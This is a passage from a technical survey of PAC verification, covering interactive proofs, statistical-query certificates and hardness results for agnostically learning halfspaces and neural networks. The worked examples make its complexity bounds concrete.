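This argument doesn't apply to improper learners either, since they might predict well with a rule from outside H. Daniely and colleagues therefore assume instead that it is hard to distinguish a sample that some rule in H fits from one with random labels. An efficient learner, proper or not, could tell them apart if it were trained on part of the sample and tested on the rest. It would do well on the test if a rule fits, but would be right only about half the time if the labels are random. Under a strong version of this assumption, they show that no efficient algorithm learns DNF formulas, or agnostically learns rules with a flat boundary to within a constant factor of Opt.

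*Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) proves that, for randomized algorithms, agnostically learning a class is equivalent to a form of refutation, which means recognizing that no rule in the class matches a set of random labels much better than chance. Vadhan showed the same for the realizable case in 2017. So an honest prover that can learn a class efficiently can also recognize when there is nothing to learn, but it still has to convince a verifier that lacks the time or data to repeat the work.

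### A class that takes either many examples or a long time

The VC dimension measures how much data learning needs when running time is unlimited. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) construct a class whose VC dimension is as small as possible but is a misleading guide to how much data a learner needs when time is limited.

The construction starts from satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables makes a logical formula φ true. If φ has satisfying assignments, let w be the first in alphabetical order. An error-correcting code turns w into a somewhat longer string, from which one can recover w even if a small fraction of the bits are wrong. The class has one rule for each formula, and each input consists of a formula and a position i. The rule for φ outputs bit i of the encoded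 w if the formula in the input is φ, and 0 otherwise. If φ has no satisfying assignment, its rule always outputs 0.

The VC dimension of this class is 1. If two inputs contain different formulas, no rule labels both of them 1. If they contain the same formula, only the rule for that formula can label either of them 1, so the class produces at most two of the four possible labelings.

Suppose the labels follow one of these rules. A learner with unlimited running time needs only on the order of 1/ε examples. If all of them have label 0, it outputs the rule that labels everything 0. Otherwise, an example with label 1 contains φ, and the learner tries assignments in order until one satisfies φ. With 1,000 variables, there are about 10³⁰¹ assignments. A learner with on the order of n/ε examples can avoid this search because it has seen most of the encoded bits that matter and can copy them into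 a table.

Blanc and colleagues prove that no learner can be both fast and sparing with examples unless RP = NP, meaning that fast randomized algorithms exist for every problem in NP. Their argument turns such a learner into an algorithm for SAT:

1. Given φ, pick m random positions, where m is the number of examples the learner needs, and guess the encoded bit at each.
2. Run the learner on these m examples with the guessed labels.
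3. Read off the bits that its hypothesis predicts for φ, decode them, and check whether the resulting assignment satisfies φ.
4. Repeat this for all 2^m possible guesses.

If φ is satisfiable, one of the guesses is right, and the learner will then probably predict nearly all the bits correctly, so decoding gives w. If φ isn't satisfiable, no assignment can pass the check. Trying all the guesses takes about a million runs of the learner when m = 20. If m grows only like log n, the number of runs is polynomial in n, so a fast learner would give a fast algorithm for SAT. Under the stronger assumption that randomized algorithms need exponential time for SAT, the learner needs exponential time whenever m is below some constant fraction of n.

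Earlier tradeoffs of this kind, starting with one by Decatur, Goldreich and Ron in 2000, relied on cryptographic or average-case assumptions. In 2008, Applebaum, Barak and Xiao gave a reason to doubt that NP-hardness could replace these assumptions. They showed that no standard reduction can prove improper learning hard from NP-hardness alone unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most researchers believe it does not. Blanc and colleagues avoid this barrier because their theorem limits examples as well as time. Their reduction fails for learners that use many examples because there are too many guesses to try.

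A prover helps a great deal with this class, even though one might expect little benefit when d = 1. For formulas with a million variables and ε = 0.05, an honest prover can draw roughly 20 million examples, copy the bits and send the verifier its table. If the labels follow a rule in the class, the verifier can test the table on about 2,000 examples, as in any realizable problem. The verifier could also learn the rule alone from those 2,000 examples, but no known method avoids an exponentially long search. The prover uses extra data so that neither party has to do that search.

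Proving optimality becomes difficult again when labels are noisy. An honest prover may then try to show that the rule for some formula φ predicts badly, which requires establishing what that rule is. The rule depends on the first assignment that satisfies φ, and the claim that no earlier assignment satisfies φ is another coNP statement.

### Proving optimality on the verifier's own sample

Complexity theorists have known since around 1990 that a prover with unlimited computing power can, through interaction, convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true coNP statement. In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum considered statements about the outcome of a polynomial-time computation, and required the honest prover to run in polynomial time too. Jin (2024), in lecture slides from the University of Toronto, describes their prover as a "muggle" and their verifier as running in nearly linear time.

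Their system, GKR, applies to computations written as circuits with gates arranged in layers. The prover states the circuit's output, and the two parties then work backwards one layer at a time. At each layer, the verifier's random questions reduce a claim about that layer to a claim about a single number computed from the layer before it, and a false claim almost always leads to another false claim. The last claim is about the input, which the verifier has, so it can check that claim itself. The verifier's time grows with the length of the input and the number of layers, but only as a power of the logarithm of the number of gates. The honest prover's time is polynomial in the number of gates. The circuit's wiring has to be regular enough for a program with very little memory to describe it.

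*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* applies GKR to the claim that a rule is the best on a sample. The protocol has four steps:

1. V draws as many labeled examples as a learner would, on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε², and sends them all to P.
2. P replies with a rule h in H and claims that its loss on the sample is within ε/2 of the lowest in H.
3. The parties express this claim as a circuit. The circuit evaluates every rule in H on every example side by side, counts each rule's correct answers, finds the highest count, and outputs 1 if h comes close enough to it.
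4. They run GKR on this circuit, with the sample as its input. V outputs h if the proof succeeds and rejects otherwise.

With a sample of this size, every rule's loss on the sample is very likely within ε/4 of its true loss. A rule that passes therefore has true loss at most Opt + ε/4 + ε/2 + ε/4 = Opt + ε.

This is delegated computation. Unlike a proof of training, it guards against skewed data, because the verifier collected the sample, and against poor training, because the circuit compares h with every rule in the class. However, the verifier saves only time, not data.

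The circuit has a huge number of gates but few layers. If H contains the rules that depend on at most 5 of 100 input bits, there are about 75 million ways to choose the bits and 4.3 billion rules for each choice. That makes about 3·10¹⁷ rules, and the circuit needs at least one gate for each. But the verifier's time depends on the number of layers, which depends on the logarithm of the number of rules, about 58 in base 2.

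The honest prover has to evaluate the whole circuit, so its running time is polynomial in the number of rules. If each rule depends on a fixed number of bits, such as 5, the running time is also polynomial in the total number of bits, and the protocol is doubly efficient for every input distribution. The protocol isn't doubly efficient for classes whose size grows exponentially. If there is a fast algorithm for finding the best rule, the parties can delegate that algorithm instead of the exhaustive search. Goldwasser and colleagues had already suggested combining their query delegation protocol with delegated computation in this way.

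### A constant number of labels for any class

Gur and colleagues then use query delegation to reduce the number of labels the verifier needs. The verifier knows the labels of only q = (8/ε)·ln(2/δ) inputs in the sample. The prover labels the whole sample and proposes a rule h. If the prover's labels match those the verifier knows, the two run GKR to show that h's error on the newly labeled sample is within ε/4 of the best rule's.

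With this q, if the prover mislabels more than an ε/8 fraction of the inputs, the verifier catches it with probability at least 1 − δ/2. If the prover mislabels at most that fraction, h is within ε/8 + ε/4 + ε/8 = ε/2 of the best rule on the correctly labeled sample, as the argument above requires. For ε = δ = 0.05, q is about 590.

The number of labels does not depend on H, and the protocol is proper and works for every input distribution. The table shows what query delegation and GKR each contribute, omitting constants and the dependence on δ.

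| Method | Labeled examples | Unlabeled inputs | Who searches H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | d/ε² | – | the learner |
| Query delegation | 1/ε | d/ε² | the verifier |
| GKR on the verifier's labeled sample | d/ε² | – | the prover |
| Query delegation with GKR | 1/ε | d/ε² | the prover |

The result covers classes that seem too hard to learn efficiently, such as the class of all circuits with n inputs and at most n^c gates, for some fixed c. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn this class, even if some circuit in it labels the data perfectly, the inputs are uniform and the learner may make membership queries. With a prover, a verifier can agnostically learn it in polynomial time.

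The honest prover has to do much more work than the verifier, because it must search all of the roughly 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ circuits with 10,000 gates. That rough count implies a VC dimension of at most about 130,000, so for ε = 0.05 the verifier needs around 50 million unlabeled inputs and 590 labels. The rest of the verifier's work takes polynomial time.

This is why Gur and colleagues say that without double efficiency the model "becomes trivial". The theory of PAC verification is supposed to distinguish classes that are easy to verify from those that are not. If the honest prover has unlimited running time, a constant number of labels is enough to verify every class of Boolean functions, and the distinction disappears. Requiring an efficient honest prover restores it. The question for each class is then whether anyone can find a near-optimal rule and prove that it is near-optimal in a reasonable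 time.

### Why this does not contradict the √d bound

The √d/ε² lower bound of Mutreja and Shafer also holds when the prover has unlimited power. For d = 100 million and ε = 0.05, it comes to about 19,000 labeled examples, whereas the protocol above uses 590.

The two theorems make different assumptions about labels. Gur and colleagues assume that a fixed function f determines every label. Mutreja and Shafer allow any distribution over inputs and labels, and their proof depends on this. In its hard case, the labels are wholly or partly random, so the same input can appear with either label.

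The protocol fails on such data because the verifier rejects honest provers. Even a prover that knows D perfectly can't predict how the coins landed when the verifier drew its examples, so it would match all 590 known labels with probability 2⁻⁵⁹⁰. If the verifier instead accepted labels that match only half the time whenever the prover says they are coin tosses, a cheating prover could pass by tossing its own coins, even if a hidden rule in H were right 70% of the time.

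If labels are fixed, the hard case in the lower bound can't arise. That case uses d inputs that H shatters, so some rule in H matches any fixed labeling of them and Opt is 0. On a larger set of inputs, there may be no rule in H that fits a fixed labeling well, but an honest prover can demonstrate this. The prover supplies the labels, the verifier checks the few hundred it knows, and the prover uses GKR to prove that no rule fits. If the labels are coin tosses, the prover can't supply anything that the verifier could check.

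The other assumption, that unlabeled inputs are free, matters for the random balanced functions of Goldwasser and colleagues, where every true label is 1 and the difficulty is finding out how often each input occurs. The protocol with GKR uses a constant number of labels for that class, but it draws at least as many unlabeled inputs as the lower bound requires, so it would save nothing on data if unlabeled inputs cost as much as labeled ones. Free unlabeled inputs would not help with the coin-toss labels, where even full knowledge of the input distribution is no use.

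PAC verification with unlimited provers is therefore trivial only when labels are fixed and unlabeled inputs aren't counted. When labels are partly random, a powerful prover can still do the search, because the protocol that runs GKR on the verifier's own labeled sample doesn't need fixed labels. But that protocol uses as many labeled examples as learning does. Using fewer requires a method suited to the class, such as the one for unions of intervals.

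In practice, the test is whether an honest prover can find out the label that the verifier already holds. A laboratory that receives part of the same blood sample usually can, but a company that predicts which patients will return to hospital within a month usually can't. Patients with identical records have different outcomes, and only the hospital knows its own patients' outcomes.

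## Verifying that a result is as good as an algorithm's

The guarantees so far compare a model with the best rule in a class H. An honest seller can give such a guarantee only if it can find a near-optimal rule, and many methods used in practice have not been proved to find one. Mutreja and Shafer mention clustering methods, which don't predict labels, and neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. They instead require the seller to show only that its model is about as good as what a particular algorithm would produce.

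### A named algorithm as the benchmark

Let A be the algorithm, and let h_A be the hypothesis it outputs when it has access to D. A may use random examples and make random choices, so h_A can differ from one run to the next. Mutreja and Shafer keep the completeness and soundness conditions but replace Opt in both with A's expected loss, so the target becomes

L_D(h) ≤ E[L_D(h_A)] + ε.

If A is an agnostic learner for H, this is the same as the original definition of PAC verification. The loss is still measured with respect to D, so skewed training data don't help a dishonest seller.

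The benchmark is an average over runs because the buyer can't know how well any one run went without seeing the examples it used. Suppose A has loss 0.10 in half its runs and 0.30 in the other half. Its expected loss is 0.20, so with ε = 0.05 the buyer may accept a model with loss 0.25, even though half the runs do much better. An honest seller whose run had loss 0.30 has to train again.

The guarantee is of little use if A performs poorly. If A's expected loss is 0.30 and the best rule in H has loss 0.10, the buyer may accept a model with loss 0.35 without ever learning that H contains a far better rule. A seller who chooses A has a reason to choose a weak algorithm.

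When A does well, the new benchmark can be stricter than a general guarantee about A. Mutreja and Shafer's example is the vertex cover problem, which asks for a small set of places on a road map such that every road has at least one end in the set. One algorithm goes through the roads in a fixed order and adds both ends of a road whenever neither is in the set yet. The resulting set is at most twice as large as the smallest possible one. Suppose the map consists of 250 separate chains, each with four places and three roads, and the algorithm reaches the middle road of each chain before the other two. It then picks 500 of the 1,000 places, which is the fewest possible. A guarantee of "at most twice the optimum" would allow all 1,000, but verification relative to the algorithm allows only slightly more than 500.

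In this example, verifying also takes less data than learning. If the buyer sees only randomly drawn roads, and no place has more than a few roads, finding a good set for n places takes on the order of n examples. If a prover sends the whole map, the buyer can check the map with an identity test on about √n examples and then run the algorithm on it.

### Gradient descent as a series of statistical queries

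Verifying training methods in general requires a common description of how they use data, and statistical queries provide one. A statistical query specifies a function φ that gives each example a value between 0 and 1, and a valid answer is any number within a tolerance τ of the average of φ over D. For example, if φ is 1 for patients who are over 60 and ill, and 0 for all other patients, the average is the share of all patients who are over 60 and ill.

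Gradient descent fits this description. It starts with some weights w₁, …, w_p and repeatedly moves each one a little in the direction that reduces the average error. Write ℓ(w; x, y) for the error on one example, which has to change smoothly with the weights, as squared error does. One step replaces each w_j with

w_j − η · E_D[∂ℓ/∂w_j],

where η is the step size. Each of these p expected values is an average over D, so a step takes p statistical queries, after rescaling the derivatives to lie between 0 and 1.

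Suppose a model with a single weight w predicts y as wx, and its error is (wx − y)². The derivative of the error with respect to w is 2x(wx − y). If w is 0.3, the algorithm queries the average of 2x(0.3x − y). If the answer is −0.2 and the step size is 0.5, w becomes 0.4, and the next query is for the average of 2x(0.4x − y). Queries that depend on earlier answers, as this one does, are called adaptive.

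*Statistical Query Algorithms for Mean Vector Estimation and Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman and Guzmán, 2015) showed that well-known methods of this kind can run on statistical queries alone. Much of the paper is about estimating a whole vector of averages, because small errors add up. If each of 1,000 derivatives is off by 0.01, the gradient as a whole can be off by 0.32.

### Why answering costs more than checking

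Adaptive queries are a problem when they are answered from a single sample. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are ill, and an analyst has records of 10,000 patients with 10,000 yes-or-no genetic markers. Each marker is present in half of the patients, independently of the others and of the illness. The analyst first asks how often each marker agrees with the diagnosis. Practically all the answers from the sample are within 2 percentage points of the true 50%. The analyst then reverses every marker that agreed less than half the time, and predicts the illness by a majority vote of all 10,000. Finally, the analyst asks how often this vote is right. The answer from the sample is about 79%, but on new patients the vote is right only half the time.

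After the reversals, each marker agrees with the diagnosis about 0.4 percentage points too often in this sample by chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The first 10,000 answers were accurate because the analyst chose those queries before seeing any data, but the analyst built the last query from the sample itself.

One remedy is to draw new examples for every query, which takes on the order of k/τ² examples for k queries. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues found that one sample can be used for many more adaptive queries if the answers don't reveal too much about it. *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Blanc, 2023) gives a particularly simple method. For each query φ, it picks some examples at random from the sample, assigns each example x a 1 with probability φ(x) and a 0 otherwise, and answers with the share of 1s. Up to logarithmic factors, this takes about √k/τ²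 examples. Steinke and Ullman proved in 2015 that any method needs at least about √k examples when the inputs can take enough different values.

Checking the answers afterwards is much cheaper, as Mutreja and Shafer and Ngo and Kim observed independently. By then the queries and answers are fixed, so a new sample has no influence on them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of one φ on m new examples is off by more than τ with probability at most 2·exp(−2mτ²). For all k averages to be right with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

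m = ln(2k/δ) / (2τ²).

With τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 18,000 examples for a single claim and 88,000 for a million claims.

The table compares the resources needed for τ = 0.01, leaving out constants and the dependence on δ. A million queries would be enough to train a model with 1,000 weights for 1,000 steps. The last column is for a model with 100 billion weights and a million steps.

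| Task | Formula | k = 1,000,000 | k = 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering adaptive queries with new examples each time | k/τ² | 10 billion | 10²¹ |
| Answering adaptive queries from one sample | √k/τ² | 10 million | 3·10¹² |
| Checking k fixed answers | log k/τ² | 138,000 | 391,000 |

The middle row shows how many examples the prover needs for a guarantee that holds even for the worst possible sequence of queries. A particular prover may need fewer. For example, the queries within one step of gradient descent don't depend on each other, so the prover could draw one new sample per step. For the larger model, that comes to about 250 billion examples instead of 3 trillion. The verifier's requirements don't depend on how the prover found its answers.

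### Partition size

Mutreja and Shafer's earlier protocol for statistical queries (2023) saves examples for another reason. It applies when the algorithm sends its queries in batches and each query takes only the values 0 and 1. The queries in a batch divide the inputs into cells, where two inputs share a cell if every query gives them the same value. The number of cells is the partition size, s. Twenty queries that test whether one protein's level is below some cutoff produce at most 21 cells, while twenty unrelated yes-or-no queries can produce about a million.

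The verifier runs A itself. For each batch of queries A sends, the verifier works out the cells and asks the prover for the probability of each. It checks the prover's list with an identity test, which takes on the order of √s/τ² examples, then answers each query by adding up the probabilities of its cells. One test covers all 2^s queries that are unions of cells. Checking that many answers by the method above would take on the order of s/τ² examples. With s = 10,000 and τ = 0.01, that is 100 million examples, compared with a million for the identity test. The honest prover, however, needs on the order of s³/τ² examples, or 10¹⁶.

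The verifier also has to repeat the whole run, because a single run may do worse than expected. Mutreja and Shafer can guarantee only that a run comes within ε/2 of the expected loss with probability at least ε/8, so their verifier runs A about 8·ln(4/δ)/ε times and keeps the hypothesis that does best on separate examples. For ε = δ = 0.05, this means about 700 runs.

The protocol is useful when an algorithm makes a huge number of queries that divide the inputs into a modest number of cells. It doesn't suit gradient descent, whose derivatives take different values for almost every example. Even after rounding them, there would be nearly as many cells as inputs, so checking the answers one by one takes far fewer examples than using the protocol. Finding the cells can also be computationally hard. If each query is an "or" of three simple conditions, deciding whether any input satisfies all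 the queries in a batch is as hard as satisfiability, the NP-complete problem Blanc and colleagues used to build their class.

### Certificates that anyone can check

Ngo and Kim use the cheap check to remove the interaction. In their scheme, a prover trains a model once and publishes it with a certificate, and any user can then check it against their own data. They call this a publicly verifiable certificate of statistical validity. For an algorithm A that makes no random choices, it works as follows:

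1. The prover runs A, answers each query to within τ/3 from its own data, and writes down the answers. It publishes the resulting hypothesis h and the list of answers.
2. The user runs A too, but gives it the published answers. If A doesn't output h, the user rejects.
3. The user estimates the true answer to every query, to within τ/3, from a sample of their own. If any estimate differs from the published answer by more than 2τ/3, the user rejects. Otherwise, the user accepts h.

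Consider an algorithm that searches for a protein level with about half of the patients below it, accepting any share between 0.45 and 0.55. It first queries the share of patients below a level of 0.5. The answer is 0.62, so the target level must be lower, and the algorithm queries 0.25. That answer is 0.30, which is too low, so it queries 0.375, gets 0.47, and stops. The prover publishes the result, 0.375, and the certificate, which is the list of answers 0.62, 0.30, 0.47.

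The certificate doesn't need to list the queries, because the user can work them out by running the algorithm. A prover who wanted the algorithm to output 0.75 instead would have to claim that fewer than half of the patients are below 0.5, but the user's own data would show that about 62% are.

The check is sound because each published answer that passes it is within 2τ/3 + τ/3 = τ of the true value. Ngo and Kim assume that A reaches its goal whenever all its answers are within τ, so h must meet the goal too. The prover needs on the order of √k/τ² examples and the user on the order of (log k)/τ². For a million queries with τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 790,000 examples for the user. This is more than in the table because the user's estimates have to be within τ/3.

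### When the user's data are different

Soundness refers to the user's own distribution, whatever data the prover trained on, as in PAC verification generally. Ngo and Kim call this universal soundness. It matters more here because one certificate has to work for many users with different data.

A hospital whose patients are older than the prover's can therefore accept the level 0.375 if the three shares are about the same among its own patients. The two populations may differ in any way the algorithm did not query.

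Honest provers have no such protection, since completeness assumes that the two distributions are identical. With τ = 0.01, the user rejects if a single average differs by 1.4 percentage points between the populations, and any of an algorithm's million queries could produce such a difference. A rejection may mean only that the user's patients are slightly different, and the model might still have worked well for them. Ngo and Kim leave a version that tolerates more difference between the distributions for future work.

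Neural networks raise a more serious difficulty. A dishonest prover can choose every answer freely within the tolerance τ. This does no harm if A has been proved to reach its goal despite such errors. Without such a proof, the certificate shows only that some run of A with answers this accurate produces h. Two such runs of gradient descent could end in very different networks, and a prover could use a million small errors to steer the weights towards a poor one. The user can measure the loss of h directly with a few thousand examples, but can't tell whether a run with unbiased errors would have done better.

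Mutreja and Shafer face the same issue in their definition, because A's expected loss depends on how its queries are answered. In their example, an algorithm asks a single query whose true answer is 0 and receives a tiny positive number whose digits encode the best hypothesis. The answer is valid, and the algorithm only has to decode it. To rule out such help, their theorem uses the valid answers that make A perform worst, or nearly worst. A model that passes is about as good as A with those answers, and A may do better in ordinary runs.

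### Algorithms that make random choices

Training usually starts from random weights and often involves further random choices. A prover who made these choices alone could try many and publish the one that gives the worst model. In an interactive protocol, the user supplies the random numbers. To avoid interaction, Ngo and Kim use a method that Fiat and Shamir introduced in 1986. The prover applies a public hash function to everything it has written in the certificate so far and uses the output as its random numbers. The user recomputes the hashes to confirm that the prover didn't choose the numbers itself.

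The prover can still change a digit in one of its answers, get new random numbers, and keep trying. How much this helps depends on the number of epochs, ℓ. (Here an epoch is a stretch of the algorithm that begins with new random numbers and then runs without any more. In machine learning, the word usually means a pass through the training data.) If the interactive version fails with probability γ, a prover who computes t hashes can succeed with probability at most

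(t + ℓ choose ℓ) · γ.

If t = 10¹⁸ and there is one epoch, as when only the starting weights are random, the factor is about 10¹⁸, so γ has to be around 10⁻²⁰ to keep the risk at 1%. With ten epochs, the factor is about 3·10¹⁷³. The bound is far too weak to be useful for an algorithm that makes new random choices at each of a million steps. The proof also assumes that the hash function is perfectly random, which is a standard assumption in cryptography but not strictly true of any real hash function.

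The algorithm must also reach its goal when the prover knows its random numbers while choosing the answers. Some algorithms work only if those numbers stay secret. For these, Ngo and Kim return to an interactive protocol, in which the user runs the algorithm, sends the prover one query at a time, and checks all the answers together at the end.

### Checking without exposing the user's data

A hospital that announces whether it accepted a model reveals something about its patients. Differential privacy limits this by requiring that altering any one patient's record change the probability of each outcome by a factor of at most e^ρ, where a smaller ρ means stronger privacy. Ngo and Kim's private verifier computes the gap between each published answer and its own estimate. It then picks one gap at random, strongly favoring the largest, and accepts if that gap is at most τ/2.

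This takes on the order of

log k/τ² + log k/(τρ)

examples. For k = 1,000,000, τ = 0.01 and ρ = 1, the second term adds about 1,400 to the 138,000 of the first. If the hospital wanted to publish its own answers to a million queries with the same privacy, it could need on the order of k/(τρ), or 100 million examples. The check is so much cheaper because it releases only one verdict.

### The cost in computation and storage

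Ngo and Kim's certificates save data but no computation, since the user has to rerun the algorithm. The user may do more work than an ordinary training run takes. For the model with 100 billion weights, a user with τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 needs about 1.9 million examples and must compute the gradient on all of them at each of the million steps. A training run that uses 2,000 examples per step does about a thousandth of that work. The user could delegate this work to the prover, but proofs of training are slow even for small networks.

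The certificate for k queries takes on the order of k·log(1/τ) bits. For τ = 0.01, one byte per answer is enough, so the answers to a million queries fit in a megabyte. The 10¹⁷ queries of the larger model take 100 petabytes, while the model itself takes 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The certificate is 500,000 times as large as the model because it contains a gradient, with one number per weight, for every training step.

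### Why near-optimality takes exponentially many queries

Ngo and Kim prove that showing a model is close to the best in H, the original goal, is infeasible in general with statistical queries. For every class of VC dimension d, a protocol needs 2^Ω(√d) queries if their tolerance is about ε, where Ω(√d) means at least a constant times √d. The bound covers interactive protocols if the verifier reveals its queries to the prover and the protocol works even when the answers depend on the verifier's random numbers.

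The proof supposes that k queries are enough. The verifier could then leave them to the prover and check the answers with about log k/ε² examples. But Mutreja and Shafer proved that the verifier needs at least about √d/ε² examples, so log k must be at least of order √d. The constants are small. With the explicit constant from their lower bound, the resulting bound on k is weak for d = 100 million, but for d = 10 billion it is more than 10⁴⁵ queries.

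The bound also applies to an algorithm that learns without help, because such an algorithm is a protocol whose verifier ignores the prover. If gradient descent makes far fewer queries than the bound requires at such a tolerance, a certificate of its answers can prove only that gradient descent might have produced the result, not that the result is nearly optimal in H for every distribution.

An algorithm can avoid the bound by using a finer tolerance. For unions of intervals, it can ask for the probability of each cell and needs only about d/ε queries, but the answers have to be so accurate that estimating them takes many more examples. The identity tests in the earlier protocols for intervals avoid the bound by counting coincidences between pairs of examples, which a statistical query can't do because it averages over single examples.

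### Strategies in bandits and games

Whether someone can verify advice about how to act also depends on the benchmark. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player chooses among n options with unknown average payoffs and learns about an option only by trying it. An adviser who recommends the best option can't prove it is the best without many trials, because any untried option might be better. *Protocols for Verifying Smooth Strategies in Bandits and Games* (Christ, Reichman and Shafer, 2025) therefore compares the advice only with smooth strategies, which choose no option with probability above some σ. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and σ is 0.001, a single overlooked option can raise such a strategy's payoff by at most 0.001. In games, the adviser similarly claims that no player could gain more than ε by switching to another smooth strategy. In slides on this work, Shafer (2025) estimates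 that verification for k players takes about k·n·σ/ε² payoff queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. For two players with a million options each, σ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, that is about 200,000 queries, while finding such strategies without an adviser takes on the order of a million.

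## Whether neural networks can be trained to near the best in their class

A seller who promises a loss within ε of Opt must find a near-optimal rule, unlike one who promises only to match a named algorithm. A class H is agnostically trainable if some efficient procedure, given random examples, outputs a hypothesis with loss at most Opt + ε with high probability. The procedure cannot assume that the labels follow a rule in H, and its hypothesis may lie outside H.

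Training neural networks usually works well in practice. But Beneventano notes in the MIT lecture slides *Training Neural Networks* that theorists can explain this success only for networks with far more weights than their data require, and that the general problem is open.

### One person playing both parts

PAC verification can't avoid this problem. Suppose a class H has a doubly efficient protocol in which both parties use only random examples. Someone who wants to learn H can then run both the verifier V and the honest prover P, giving each its own set of examples and passing the messages between them. By completeness, V outputs an ε-good hypothesis with probability at least 1 − δ. The procedure takes polynomial time under Goldwasser and colleagues' definition of double efficiency, so it is an efficient agnostic learner for H.

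So if no efficient agnostic learner exists for H, no such protocol exists either, however many examples the verifier draws. The argument does not use soundness, so letting the verifier accept a bad hypothesis more often would not help.

The converse is also true, because a verifier with an efficient learner can ignore the prover and learn H itself. The classes with doubly efficient protocols are therefore exactly the agnostically trainable ones. This equivalence does not determine whether a protocol lets the verifier use fewer examples.

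By the same reasoning, a protocol that guarantees the relaxed target, α·Opt + ε, yields a learner with that guarantee, and a protocol for one input distribution yields a learner for that distribution. If the prover makes membership queries, the resulting learner must make them too, so the protocol for parities with noise doesn't contradict the hardness of learning them from random examples.

### Halfspaces

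A halfspace is a rule with a flat boundary. It multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a cutoff. A halfspace is also the simplest neural network, a single threshold unit. Its VC dimension is n + 1, so on the order of n/ε² examples are enough to identify a near-optimal halfspace, but computing one from those examples is difficult.

If some halfspace labels every example correctly, linear programming finds one quickly. Efficient methods also work if Opt, the fraction of examples that the best halfspace mislabels, is of order (log n)/n. Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can do noticeably better than a coin toss on every distribution, even if Opt is as small as exp(−(log n)^(1−c)) for a constant c between 0 and 1. For n = 1,000,000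 and c = 1/2, ignoring constants, efficient methods work up to an Opt of about 0.0014%, and the problem becomes hard by the time Opt reaches about 2%.

The result covers improper learners, because it applies to any two-label hypothesis a learner might output. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. One of these problems is to estimate the length of a lattice's shortest nonzero vector to within a polynomial factor. Cryptographers base encryption schemes on the same assumption. The assumption concerns the worst case, so an efficient halfspace learner would have to yield an efficient method that works for every lattice.

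Tiegel's proof uses data that look random but contain a hidden pattern. The inputs lie in thin parallel sheets, all perpendicular to a secret direction, and the labels alternate from one sheet to the next. Within each sheet, the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. If the lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can distinguish these data from Gaussian inputs labeled by coin tosses.

Someone who knew the secret direction could label almost every input correctly with a polynomial that changes sign between neighbouring sheets. The sign of a polynomial is also a halfspace if each product of inputs counts as a separate coordinate. With two inputs and degree 2, the coordinates are x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². So a good halfspace exists, and a learner that found one would do better than chance on fresh examples. That would reveal the sheets, which no efficient algorithm can do under the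 assumption.

Earlier proofs used assumptions that are less well understood. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) assumes that random K-XOR formulas are hard to refute. Such a formula is a long list of random conditions, each of which requires an odd or an even number of K chosen variables to be true, and refuting it means certifying that no assignment satisfies many more than half of the conditions. The result also covers improper learners, and it rules out approximating Opt even to within a factor that grows faster than any power of log n.

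Under either assumption, halfspaces have no doubly efficient PAC verification protocol that works for all distributions when both parties use random examples. This remains true if the protocol is allowed to be improper or if the target is relaxed to 10·Opt + ε.

The same hardness result applies to neural networks of polynomial size, since they can express every halfspace. The lowest loss among networks is therefore at most the lowest loss among halfspaces, so a learner that gets within ε of the best network would have loss at most ε above that of the best halfspace. The result still applies when the learner outputs a network, because it holds for learners that may output any hypothesis.

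These theorems show only that some distributions are hard. Hospital records probably aren't arranged in hidden alternating sheets, so a seller may well be able to train a near-optimal model on them, but neither the seller nor the buyer has a general theorem that guarantees this.

### Where gradient descent gets no signal

Almost everyone trains neural networks by gradient descent, which can fail even when Opt is zero and another method would succeed. *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016) shows that neither well-behaved inputs nor a well-behaved rule behind the labels is enough by itself to ensure that training succeeds.

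Shamir's example with well-behaved inputs is a rule that rises and falls like a wave along a secret direction w, which a small network can express. One such rule is cos(5·w·x), where x is Gaussian and w has length 1. The average of cos(5·v·x)·cos(5·w·x) measures how well a guessed direction v matches w. It is about 0.5 if the guess is exactly right, 0.34 if it is 10 degrees off, and 0.0003 if it is 45 degrees off. If the two directions are perpendicular, the average is e⁻²⁵, or about 10⁻¹¹. In high dimensions, a random guess is almost always nearly perpendicular to w, and detecting such a weak signal would take on the order of 10²¹ examples.

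The gradient is also almost the same whatever w is, unless the network is already close to the answer. The loss is flat nearly everywhere, though Shamir notes that it may have no bad local minima for training to get stuck in.

For well-behaved rules, Shamir proves under a cryptographic assumption that each network in a family of small networks is hard to learn on some input distribution. The result applies to algorithms for which stretching or rotating the data doesn't change the predictions, such as gradient descent after a common preprocessing step called whitening.

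In *Provable limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2018) study parities without noise. In one experiment, they generated 13 × 13 grids with each square black or white at random, and labeled each one by whether it had an odd or even number of black squares. A network with three hidden layers of 128 units learned the 1,000 training images but did no better than guessing on 1,000 new ones.

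Their explanation uses a quantity called cross-predictability. Pick two rules F and F′ at random from the ones that might have produced the labels, and write their outputs as +1 and −1. The cross-predictability is

E over F and F′ of ( E_X[F(X)·F′(X)] )².

Two different parities are uncorrelated, so for parities on n bits this equals the chance of picking the same one twice, which is 2⁻ⁿ. The network's current function is therefore almost certainly unrelated to the right answer, and so are the slightly altered versions that gradient descent compares it with. Abbe and Sandon prove that for large enough n, gradient descent with a little random noise fails to learn a random parity in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps. For n = 1,000, that is about 10³⁰ steps, and the result holds even when the noise has a variance as low as 10⁻³⁰.

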